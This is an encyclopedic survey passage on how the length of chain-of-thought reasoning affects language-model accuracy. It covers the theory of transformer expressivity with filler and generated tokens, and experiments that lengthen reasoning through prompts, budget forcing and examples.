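# Effects of reasoning length on accuracy in language models

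## Reasoning tokens and the explanations of why they help

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. They often answer a question more accurately if they write out some reasoning first. Wei, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) by putting a few worked examples before the question, so that the model imitated the working as well as the answer. In the paper's opening problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answers straight away gives 27, but one that has seen a worked example writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives 9. They called this working a chain of thought, a term that now covers any step-by-step reasoning before an answer.

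Developers have since trained models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model's chains of thought average over 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

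Many experiments find that longer reasoning improves accuracy, in some cases even when the added text contains very little information. Since 2025, however, a series of studies has found that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. How to interpret either result depends on what an extra token does for the model.

### One token at a time

The network produces each token in a forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. Each input token enters as a list of numbers, and a fixed number of layers transform these lists in sequence. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. The network then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

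Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes, $M$ is the network and $\oplus$ means "append". Only the text carries information from one pass to the next. In practice the software also keeps the lists of numbers it has already computed for earlier tokens, to save time, but these hold nothing that the network could not work out again from the same text.

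Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates between the question and its final answer, and a reasoning trace is the full sequence of them for one attempt. A model that answers the apple problem immediately has to subtract and add within a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it writes "3" first, the 3 becomes part of its input, and it only has to add.

Each reasoning token therefore adds computation, because it gives the next pass one more position, where every layer calculates a new list of numbers that later positions can use. The token also adds text to the input of later passes.

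Giving an ordinary model more text always gives it more computation too. It is nearly possible to add computation alone by using filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The network's computations at each dot still depend on the question, so the dots leave room for useful work. That work has to happen in parallel, because a dot cannot carry a finished result to the next step.

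### Three accounts, and one problem answered four ways

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) ask how much of the gain from a chain of thought comes from breaking a task down as a person would, and how much comes from the greater computation that additional tokens allow. On the added-computation account, reasoning tokens help because they give the model more computation before it answers. This is compatible with other explanations, but the pure added-computation account is not, because it holds that extra computation is the only way the tokens help and that their content makes no difference.

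According to the content account, reasoning tokens help because of the facts, intermediate results and checks they express. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) calls this the "semantic-trace hypothesis" and tests it against the "forward-pass-computation hypothesis".

Levy and colleagues propose the state account, which treats reasoning tokens as the stored state of a running process. On this account, the specific tokens matter because they carry results to later passes, but their role in the model's computation need not match what a human reader takes them to mean.

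The accounts lead to different expectations about four ways a model could answer many problems like the one about the apples. It could answer directly or after forty dots. It could also answer after about twelve tokens of terse steps: "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9." Or it could take about forty tokens to write out the same steps: "The cafeteria began with twenty-three apples. The cooks used twenty of them for lunch, and twenty-three minus twenty leaves three. Then they bought six more, and three plus six makes nine."

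| Before the answer | Pure added-computation account | Content account | State account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lowest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
| Forty dots | As accurate as the wordy steps | No better than nothing | Little better than nothing |
| Terse steps, twelve tokens | Better than nothing, worse than the dots | Well above nothing | Well above nothing |
| Wordy steps, forty tokens | As accurate as the dots | Same as the terse steps, unless the extra words add a fact or a check | Same as the terse steps, unless the extra tokens store another result |

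The riskiest prediction in the table is that forty dots should beat a correct worked solution of twelve tokens. Wei and colleagues tested dots in 2022, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested them at a range of lengths in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Neither group found a gain over answering directly. Those were older models, but the experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) show that filler raises the accuracy of recent ones, up to a point. This supports the mild added-computation account. If the pure account were right, dots would do as well as real steps, but in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) filler did better than no reasoning and worse than an ordinary chain of thought.

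The table doesn't distinguish the content account from the state account, since plain arithmetic steps both express the right result and store it. A fifth way of answering would distinguish them. Levy and colleagues, using a different calculation, imagine a process that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads back. For the apples, such a model would write 13 and 19 and then answer 9. A human reader would call these steps wrong, but on the state account they work as well as any others.

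Real models probably don't work this neatly, but experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) suggest that the presence of intermediate values matters more than their form, which fits the state account well. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the exact phrasing carries hidden information by having a language model reword the chain of thought. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact phrasing did not explain the benefit for the model they tested. This result does not count against the idea that the tokens store intermediate results, because a rewording of the apple solution would still contain the 3 and the 9.

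### How studies vary length

Researchers have six main ways to make a model's reasoning longer or shorter, and each usually changes something besides length.

The oldest way to vary reasoning length is through the prompt. Researchers give the model longer or shorter worked examples to imitate, or tell it how much to write. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that set a maximum number of tokens, set a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, or asked the model in general terms to think for a short or long time. Such prompts also change the kind of reasoning the model produces. Wang and Reid point out that examples are often lengthened by adding lines such as "Read the question again", which may supply useful structure as well as length.

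Filler tokens come closest to adding computation by itself, but they remove the written steps, and a long row of dots before an answer is unusual input for a model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that this unusual input caused slight drops in accuracy on some of their tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tests 17 types of filler on four-digit multiplication with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B and finds that the gain varies considerably between them. Some fillers helped partly by shifting the model into a different mode of behaviour, so their gains can't be attributed to added computation alone.

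Many reasoning models have an effort setting, marked low, medium or high, that controls how much they reason. OpenAI's model card plots accuracy against average length at each setting. Raising the setting changes the trace's content as well as its length. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which links reasoning to biased outputs, moving gpt-oss-120b from low to medium effort lengthened its average trace from 24 to 86 tokens and raised the rate at which it acknowledged bias from 1.5% to 7.1%. At low effort the median trace was empty, so the model often had no trace in which to acknowledge bias. The labels are also not comparable between vendors. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data work, lists models for which two labels refer to the same setting, such as "medium" and "high" for Kimi K3 and "high" and "extra-high" for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

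Budget forcing uses software to control when a model stops reasoning. A reasoning model marks the end of its reasoning with a special token. To lengthen the reasoning, the software in Muennighoff and colleagues' procedure blocks that token when the model is about to produce it and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token early, and the model has to answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions of the lengthening procedure, one that varies the number of times "Wait" is added and one that keeps adding it until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens.

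Adding "Wait" to keep a model reasoning also hints that something may be wrong. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it returns to the question, counts again and gets three. The extra computation may have helped, but so may the suggestion to check. Blocking the end token too often can also make the model repeat itself, in which case the added text contains little further reasoning.

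Researchers also sample many answers to the same question and compare the short ones with the long ones, each at its natural length, meaning the length the model produces without instruction or intervention. In these comparisons, length may reflect errors rather than cause them, because a model tends to write more on attempts that are going badly. *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds that wrong attempts also differ in content. Among traces of similar length from a small Nvidia model on AIME problems, the wrong ones contain more unproductive self-reflection than the right ones.

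Researchers can also rewrite a trace, keeping its steps but changing how many words it spends on them, and have the model answer from the new version. This gives the tightest control over content, but the model is given text it would not have written. Wang and Reid checked 335 wordy rewrites against the target model's own predictions, and every one failed at the first token, even when the same model had done the rewriting. Rewriting can also change the quality of the prose, and a clearer explanation might help for reasons that have little to do with its length.

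### Overthinking and redundant reasoning

Researchers use "overthinking" for two different findings. The first is that models produce redundant reasoning, such as repeated checks of a correct answer, which uses more tokens without changing accuracy. The second, which is overthinking in the stricter sense, is that further reasoning lowers accuracy, as when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

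*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "overthinking" mainly to mean redundant reasoning. In its best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions when asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model reached the answer after 39 of its 901 tokens, and the other 862 did not change it. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as additional thought tokens that bring no gain in performance, which covers both redundant reasoning and reasoning that lowers performance. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also discusses both under the same heading.

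*Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, uses the word in a third way, to describe how the gpt-oss models spend more tokens on questions they get wrong. That could just mean that hard questions take longer, and the same models did better overall when the testers raised their effort to high.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, offer a cleaner way to tell the two apart. They cut a single trace after each step, make the model answer from what it has written so far, and find the first cut at which the answer is correct. They count everything after that point as overthinking, and call it "verbose" (redundant) if the final answer is still correct and "harmful" if it is wrong.

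Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, also cut traces at many points, but they sample 16 answers at each cut to measure accuracy there. They take the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, then measure what share of the tokens comes after it and how much accuracy the model has lost by the end. Averaged over six models, 78.8% of the tokens on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, came after the best point, and accuracy fell by only 1.83 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a smaller share of the tokens, 61.4%, came after the best point, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points. The amount of surplus reasoning is evidently a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. The measured losses may be somewhat too large, because the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements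 tends to be an overestimate. This probably matters more on GPQA, where a model's repeated answers are likely to vary more than on problems it nearly always gets right.

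## What extra tokens let a transformer compute, in theory

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Extra tokens always give a transformer more computation, but some calculations need serial computation, in which each step uses the result of the step before. Filler tokens add parallel computation, which can run at the same time. To get much more serial computation, a transformer has to generate tokens and read them back.

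### Dots add width and generated tokens add depth

Putting 100 dots between the question and the answer makes a 60-layer model do 6,000 more layer computations, 60 for each dot. The model processes the dots in parallel. Layer 31 at one position can use what layer 30 computed at earlier positions, but nothing that a higher layer computed there. Information can only move up through the layers, so every path from the question to the answer is at most 60 layers long, however many dots it passes through.

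If the model generates 100 tokens before answering, the result at the top of each column determines a token that enters at the bottom of the next. The hundredth token can therefore depend on up to 6,000 layers in sequence, and the pass that produces the answer adds another 60. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero, and use it to explain why Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots.

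The longer path exists only if the tokens depend on what the model has computed. If the model generated a dot every time, the text would be the same as if a researcher had typed the dots, and the path would again be 60 layers long.

A layer is itself a series of smaller operations, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how many of them must happen in sequence during one forward pass of a standard transformer:

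$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is how many numbers the model keeps at each position, and $S$ is the number of tokens in the text. Text length affects the depth slightly because attention sums contributions from every position, and adding $S$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 S$ rounds. For a 60-layer model with $d$ = 4,096 and a 28-token question, adding 100 dots raises the depth from 4,200 operations to 4,320, or about 3%, while generating 100 tokens multiplies it by about a hundred.

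Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, conclude that any sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through its written text. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, and that developers have instead added serial computation through longer written reasoning. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

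### Three classes of problem

To prove what a transformer can and cannot do, theorists compare it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that turns input bits into a yes or no. They fix the number of layers and ask which problems remain solvable as the input length, $n$, grows. The number of gates may grow too, but only as fast as some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ ("polynomially"). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results, most of which involve three classes of problem:

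- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** also allows majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- **P** contains everything that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time, with no limit on how many steps depend on one another.

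Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, separates AC0 from TC0. Two layers of counting gates can compute it in parallel, without reading along the string and flipping a switch at each 1. For 10110, the first layer checks whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these values, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, where 1 means odd. AC0 circuits cannot count in this way, and mathematicians have proved that they cannot compute parity.

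A long chain of dependent updates is harder to shorten. One example is a row of five cups and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, where the problem is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. Nobody has found a fixed-depth circuit for this, and most theorists believe there isn't one. However, the depth needed is much smaller than the number of instructions, because each round of merging can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 instructions to one. A network with 60 layers might therefore be able to handle quite a long list. No shortcut of this kind is known for the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output from its description. Each gate in the circuit may depend on the gates before it.

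Every problem in AC0 is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is in P. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that, of these two inclusions, only the first has been proved strict. TC0 and P could still be the same class, although few theorists expect it. Most claims that a transformer "cannot" perform some serial computation depend on the conjecture that TC0 and P differ, or on a similar one.

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, so it behaves like a fixed-depth circuit. The problems it can solve depend on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. With a constant number of bits, it can only solve problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, attention can average accurately over the whole input, and the limit rises to TC0. Sixteen bits are enough to number 65,536 positions, so growing precision arguably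 describes real models better at ordinary lengths.

### What padding makes possible

Adding dots can let a transformer reach these limits but not exceed them. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that a polynomial number of filler tokens, which they call pause tokens, allows constant-precision transformers to solve every problem in AC0 and transformers with growing precision to solve every problem in TC0. In their construction, each pause token represents one gate of a circuit or one wire between gates. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer.

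*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that without padding, a given model's computation grows as one fixed power of the input length, while classes like TC0 allow any power. For constant precision, London and Kanade prove that padding lets a transformer compute more, at least if the network may have different weights for each input length. They could not prove a gain for growing precision, because too little is known about which problems need large TC0 circuits.

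*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) also reaches TC0, but in a different way and with a single set of weights for all input lengths. Each filler token handles one combination of input positions. Suppose the input is 20 numbers, one per token, and the question is whether any three of them are equally spaced, like 4, 9 and 14. With 20³ = 8,000 filler dots, every choice of three positions can be checked in parallel, one per dot, and attention can then detect whether any dot found a match. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers.

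Those simplifications matter little. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to the softmax attention that real models use, and to models of any width, provided that each position has enough bits to identify it. Only precision and depth change the class of solvable problems.

The amount of padding is a more serious obstacle to applying these theorems. "Polynomial" can mean far more dots than the question has tokens, as in the example with 8,000 dots, and Svete and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out the minimum for particular problems. An experiment that adds 40 or 100 dots to a long question may use much less padding than the proofs use.

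Filler tokens such as dots also cannot fully replace additional layers. London and Kanade prove that, at constant precision and for any fixed number of layers, there are problems that a transformer cannot solve with any polynomial amount of padding but that a deeper padded transformer can. Their proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

Depth can also come from looping, which means running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Sixty layers looped twice are as deep as 120. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that padded transformers whose number of loops grows as $(\log n)^d$ with input length $n$ solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, a version of TC0 in which circuit depth may grow at the same rate. With $d$ = 1, an input of 1,024 tokens needs on the order of ten loops. That is enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network, which a fixed-depth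 transformer probably cannot do for inputs of every size. Larger values of $d$ cover more of NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Looping is slower than adding pause tokens because, as *Catch Your Breath* (2025) points out, loops have to run one after another, whereas a computer can process pause tokens simultaneously.

### What generated tokens make possible

Generated tokens let a transformer compute more, and how much more depends on how many it may write. The main results come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The table gives the rough scale for a 1,000-token question, ignoring constant factors.

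| Tokens generated | For a 1,000-token question | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | About 10 | Little or nothing beyond TC0 |
| In proportion to $n$ | About 1,000 | Any task that needs one reading and a fixed set of memory states, including the five cups |
| In proportion to $n^2$ | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
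| Any fixed power of $n$ | No single figure | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs assume growing precision, the same simplified attention as in the padding theorem, and small changes to the standard architecture. They construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each generated token records the state the machine entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To read a position on the tape, the transformer retrieves the most recent token that recorded a visit there.

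Very short chains add so little because a parallel circuit can try all of them. Li and colleagues explain that if a chain has ten tokens with two options each, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all at once, find the one in which each token is what the model would have written, and output that chain's answer. With 100 such tokens there would be about 10³⁰ chains, far too many to check this way.

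Beyond a certain length, more steps always bring new abilities. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with about $r(n)$ generated tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number, however small. The symbol $\subsetneq$ means that the set on the right contains everything on the left and something more. With $r(n) = n$ and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, for example, the comparison at $n$ = 1,000 is between about 1,000 tokens and about 2,000. The theorem does not depend on any conjecture about TC0 and P, but it only covers chains at least as long as the input. Many real reasoning traces are much longer than the question, so this is less of a restriction than it might seem.

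Li and colleagues also tested the difference between serial and parallel tasks by training small transformers from scratch. When the task was to track the rearrangement of five items, models that wrote out the arrangement after each instruction did well, while models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Training on written steps gives a model more examples to learn from as well as more computation, so the researchers also trained control models to predict the same intermediate arrangements at the input positions, without being able to read their predictions back in. These models did not solve the task well either. On addition with remainders, which can be done in parallel like parity, shallow control models could handle inputs of moderate length.

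So if TC0 and P differ, as nearly everyone expects, generating tokens lets a transformer solve some problems that no polynomial number of dots would let it solve. This is consistent with the added-computation account, since depth is a form of computation, but it is harder to reconcile with the pure version of that account, because generated tokens add depth only when they vary with what the model has worked out. The tokens do not have to make sense to a reader, however. The records in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would be unreadable to anyone who didn't know the encoding, which fits the state account better than the content account.

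### Possible networks and trained ones

These theorems concern the best network that could exist, which training may not find. For example, London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity on strings of 20 to 300 bits, with and without one pause token per bit. When trained only on the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length, even though a two-layer solution by counting was already known.

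The models learned parity well with pause tokens, but only after the researchers supplied hints. They trained each pause token to answer one of the counting questions, such as whether the string contained at least seven 1s. An ordinary model without pause tokens fell to chance by about 100 bits, but it was trained with different hints. It had to predict the running parity at each bit, because most positions in such a model cannot access the whole string. A fairer comparison is a model without pause tokens that could attend in both directions, and so could be trained with the counting hints. It was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, but the model with pause tokens still did better. Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough for parity in their experiments, so the ordinary model probably failed because of difficulty in learning rather than a limit on what its architecture could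 represent.

If no transformer of a given kind can solve a problem at every input length, training cannot produce one that does. Even when some transformer can solve it, a trained model may never learn how, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution in their 2023 paper. The theoretical limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so a 60-layer network may still handle every cup puzzle that anyone actually gives it.

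The theorems also cannot predict a drop in accuracy. A larger token allowance never shrinks the set of solvable problems, because the best network could ignore any tokens it did not need. But a trained model has to read everything it has written, and its weights were not chosen to ignore unneeded tokens, so only experiments can show whether another thousand tokens will help.

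## Experiments that lengthen the reasoning through the prompt

Before reasoning models existed, researchers who wanted a longer chain of thought mostly had to ask for it in the prompt. The claim that longer reasoning helps even when it adds no information comes from a 2024 experiment of this kind.

### Examples with more steps

Most early work on chain-of-thought prompting reused the eight examples that Wei and colleagues had written by hand. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with the examples that had the most steps, counting each line of working as a step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the new examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the handwritten ones. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 55.4% for GPT-3 and from 61.0% to 66.6% for Codex, a related OpenAI model. Codex also wrote more steps itself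 when the examples had more steps.

Longer examples also lengthen the prompt, so Fu and colleagues tested whether prompt length explained the gain. On 200 GSM8K problems, eight examples of nine steps gave 58.5% accuracy, while 24 examples of three steps gave 51%, although both prompts contained 72 steps. Choosing the examples with the most text instead of the most steps gave 57%, or three fewer correct answers than the nine-step examples. The choice mattered much more on MathQA, where the worked solutions are messier. Accuracy there was 31% with the most text and 42.5% with the most steps.

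The number of steps per example therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text. But a nine-step example usually comes from a harder problem and shows more calculations, so this experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. The gain was largest on problems that needed few steps, and two smaller models gained almost nothing.

### Longer examples without new information

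Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, tried to vary length alone. They had GPT-4 rewrite the working in each example to include extra steps, which they intended to add no new information about the task. There were five kinds of extra step:

- thinking about the important words in the question
- reading the question again
- repeating the current state of the problem
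- checking the answer
- writing an equation

They tested GPT-3.5 on eight datasets. Five contain arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. In the other two, the model has to join the last letters of several words (Letter) or follow a coin through a series of flips (Coin).

Jin and colleagues compared three ordinary prompts with longer versions of each. The first prompt has no examples and tells the model to think step by step. Its longer version adds "you must think more steps". The second uses handwritten examples. The third, called Auto-CoT, uses examples with reasoning that the model wrote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each ordinary prompt and then with its longer version.

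| Dataset | Instruction only | Handwritten examples | Auto-CoT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.5 → 95.2 | 93.5 → 97.0 | 94.0 → 97.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 → 76.1 | 64.7 → 70.1 | 65.8 → 78.8 |
| AQuA | 55.6 → 62.1 | 55.0 → 62.5 | 65.0 → 64.0 |
| SingleEq | 87.4 → 87.4 | 92.1 → 89.0 | 92.0 → 92.7 |
| SVAMP | 80.0 → 80.0 | 82.3 → 85.2 | 81.9 → 83.7 |
| StrategyQA | 58.3 → 72.6 | 65.3 → 68.9 | 65.3 → 70.3 |
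| Letter | 69.0 → 69.0 | 75.0 → 77.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
| Coin | 93.0 → 97.0 | 92.7 → 97.3 | 93.0 → 99.0 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in three. The largest gains, of 12 to 14 points, were on GSM8K and StrategyQA. Jin and colleagues also report that accuracy rose roughly linearly as they added up to six steps to the examples. When they repeated the GSM8K test with other models, the older text-davinci-002 gained the most, and they could add the most steps for GPT-4 without lowering its accuracy.

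They also tried shortening the reasoning. They picked two consecutive sentences at random and told GPT-4 to merge them into one without losing information. Accuracy fell to about the level the model reached with no examples. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than whether it is correct.

The gains in the table are probably somewhat too large, because for each dataset Jin and colleagues report the score for the number of added steps that worked best, an advantage the ordinary prompts did not have. This makes the three falls more interesting, since even the best number of added steps did worse than the ordinary examples. Accuracy fell by only one point on AQuA, but it fell by three on SingleEq and more than two on Letter, much more than scores varied between repeated runs.

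### What the added steps contain

A more serious problem is that most of the added steps are useful reasoning. A careful reader could get every fact in them from the question or from general knowledge, but the same is true of any correct working. In the apple problem, the 3 left after lunch also follows from the question, and writing it down still makes the problem easy.

The paper's sample prompts show this. The example for repeating the state follows a coin through four people's turns and writes "coin is now tail up" or similar after a turn, which is the result needed for the next turn. The equation example sets up $x + 5 - 63 = 14$ for a problem about children on a bus, solves it to get 72, and then subtracts 63. The checking example begins a last-letter puzzle by noting that four words must give a four-letter answer, which would catch a missing letter. In the example about words, the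 question is whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and thinking about the words brings up the fact that the museum is in New York.

Rereading the question comes closest to adding only length, but the sample also includes a statement of what the problem asks for, text about searching for information about money, and an extra equation, 85 − 50 = 35.

The content, state and pure added-computation accounts would all predict gains from steps like these, so the results cannot show which one is right. The merging test has the same weakness. If GPT-4 merged "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9" into "23 − 20 + 6 = 9", the new sentence would arguably contain the same information, but a model that imitated it would never write down the 3.

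Jin and colleagues also changed the examples, not the model's own trace. The examples come before the question, so the model processes them without having seen it. Any benefit from added computation on the question must therefore come through the trace that the model writes afterwards, and the prompt controls the length and style of that trace only indirectly. In a partial replication, Wang and Reid lengthened the traces themselves and found gains in most comparisons, but typically of only one to four points.

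The instruction to "think more steps" avoids some of these objections because the researchers supplied no reasoning for the model to copy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 76.1% with this instruction, compared with 70.1% with the longer handwritten examples. But the model decided what to add, and may well have added calculations it would otherwise have skipped.

### Wrong reasoning in the examples

The claim that length matters more than correctness rests mainly on a test in which Jin and colleagues put one mistake into each example. The mistakes had little effect on arithmetic. In their sample, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the altered working reads "10 + 8 = 48", but the next sentence still gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. Since the example is nearly all correct, a model could easily treat the mistake as a typing error. On puzzles like Coin, however, they found that one wrong result often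 broke the whole chain of reasoning. That makes sense if later steps depend on earlier results, but is hard to explain if only the length matters.

In another test, they disturbed the examples more by changing the numbers in the example questions. In the sample they print, the working no longer makes sense. It starts from 54 pictures when the question gives 66, and it divides 12 pictures among six albums but puts seven in each. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 78.8% to 75.2% with the longer Auto-CoT examples, and from 70.1% to 69.6% with the longer handwritten ones.

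Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, had already run a more thorough version of this experiment. They rewrote every example by hand so that the working did not lead to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The rewritten working subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. They also made versions with the steps out of order, and versions about a different subject with different numbers. They prompted text-davinci-002 with these examples and tested it on 800 GSM8K problems.

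| Working in the examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None, answer only | 15.4% |
| Correct | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but about the question | 39.5% |
| Correct steps in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| About a different subject, with different numbers | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid working kept most of the benefit. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), logically invalid examples worked nearly as well as valid ones on a varied set of hard tasks. The content of reasoning may still matter, because Wang and colleagues found that when the model got the right answer after invalid examples, its own working was almost always valid. The model had copied the format of the examples, step-by-step working about the question, and filled it with correct reasoning learned in training.

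The bottom row of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim about length. The irrelevant examples contained about as much working as the correct ones, but the model did worse with them than with examples that had no working. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the model's traces in this condition and found that 15 were about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The model did more computation by generating reasoning tokens before its answer, but the tokens did not help it solve the problem.

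### Newer models gain less

GPT-3 would often answer without showing any reasoning unless the prompt told it to. Developers have since trained models on a lot of step-by-step reasoning, and the benefit of including examples in the prompt has largely disappeared. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told every model to reason step by step and varied the examples. With recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, eight examples were usually no better than none. Even examples chosen by Fu and colleagues' method beat the prompt without examples in only a few settings, by around 0.2 points. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still improved considerably with examples, which is consistent with the earlier results.

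Part of the apparent benefit of examples also came from grading errors. Cheng and colleagues found that common testing software took the last number in a response as the answer, so it misread answers that models had boxed as instructed. Examples led the models to use a format that the software could read. With the grading corrected, models did best without examples.

Much longer examples, using up to four responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave the Qwen2.5 models little or no improvement over having no examples. The models also did not learn to reflect on their work from these responses. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models were mostly ignoring the examples.

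Worked examples in the prompt can even lower accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. It scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own earlier solutions, so the drop probably came from having to imitate an unfamiliar style. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% to about 80% with the dataset's examples, but it did slightly better still when the researchers started its response with "Let's think step by step".

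Telling a newer model to think more may not help either. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested such an instruction on a chemistry reasoning model at three stages of its training, using 5,000 reactions with eight attempts at each. Accuracy fell by 0.90, 0.26 and 0.42 points. Only the first drop was statistically clear, and it came from answers that the grading software could not read. Among the readable answers at that stage, accuracy was about a point higher with the instruction, though leaving out some answers makes the comparison less reliable.

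GPT-3.5 had gained 12 points on GSM8K from almost the same instruction. The tasks are very different, but the contrast fits the other results with newer models. A longer prompt helps most when it makes a model write out steps it would otherwise skip, and helps less when the model already writes them, even though every extra token still gives it more computation.

### Many ways to write less

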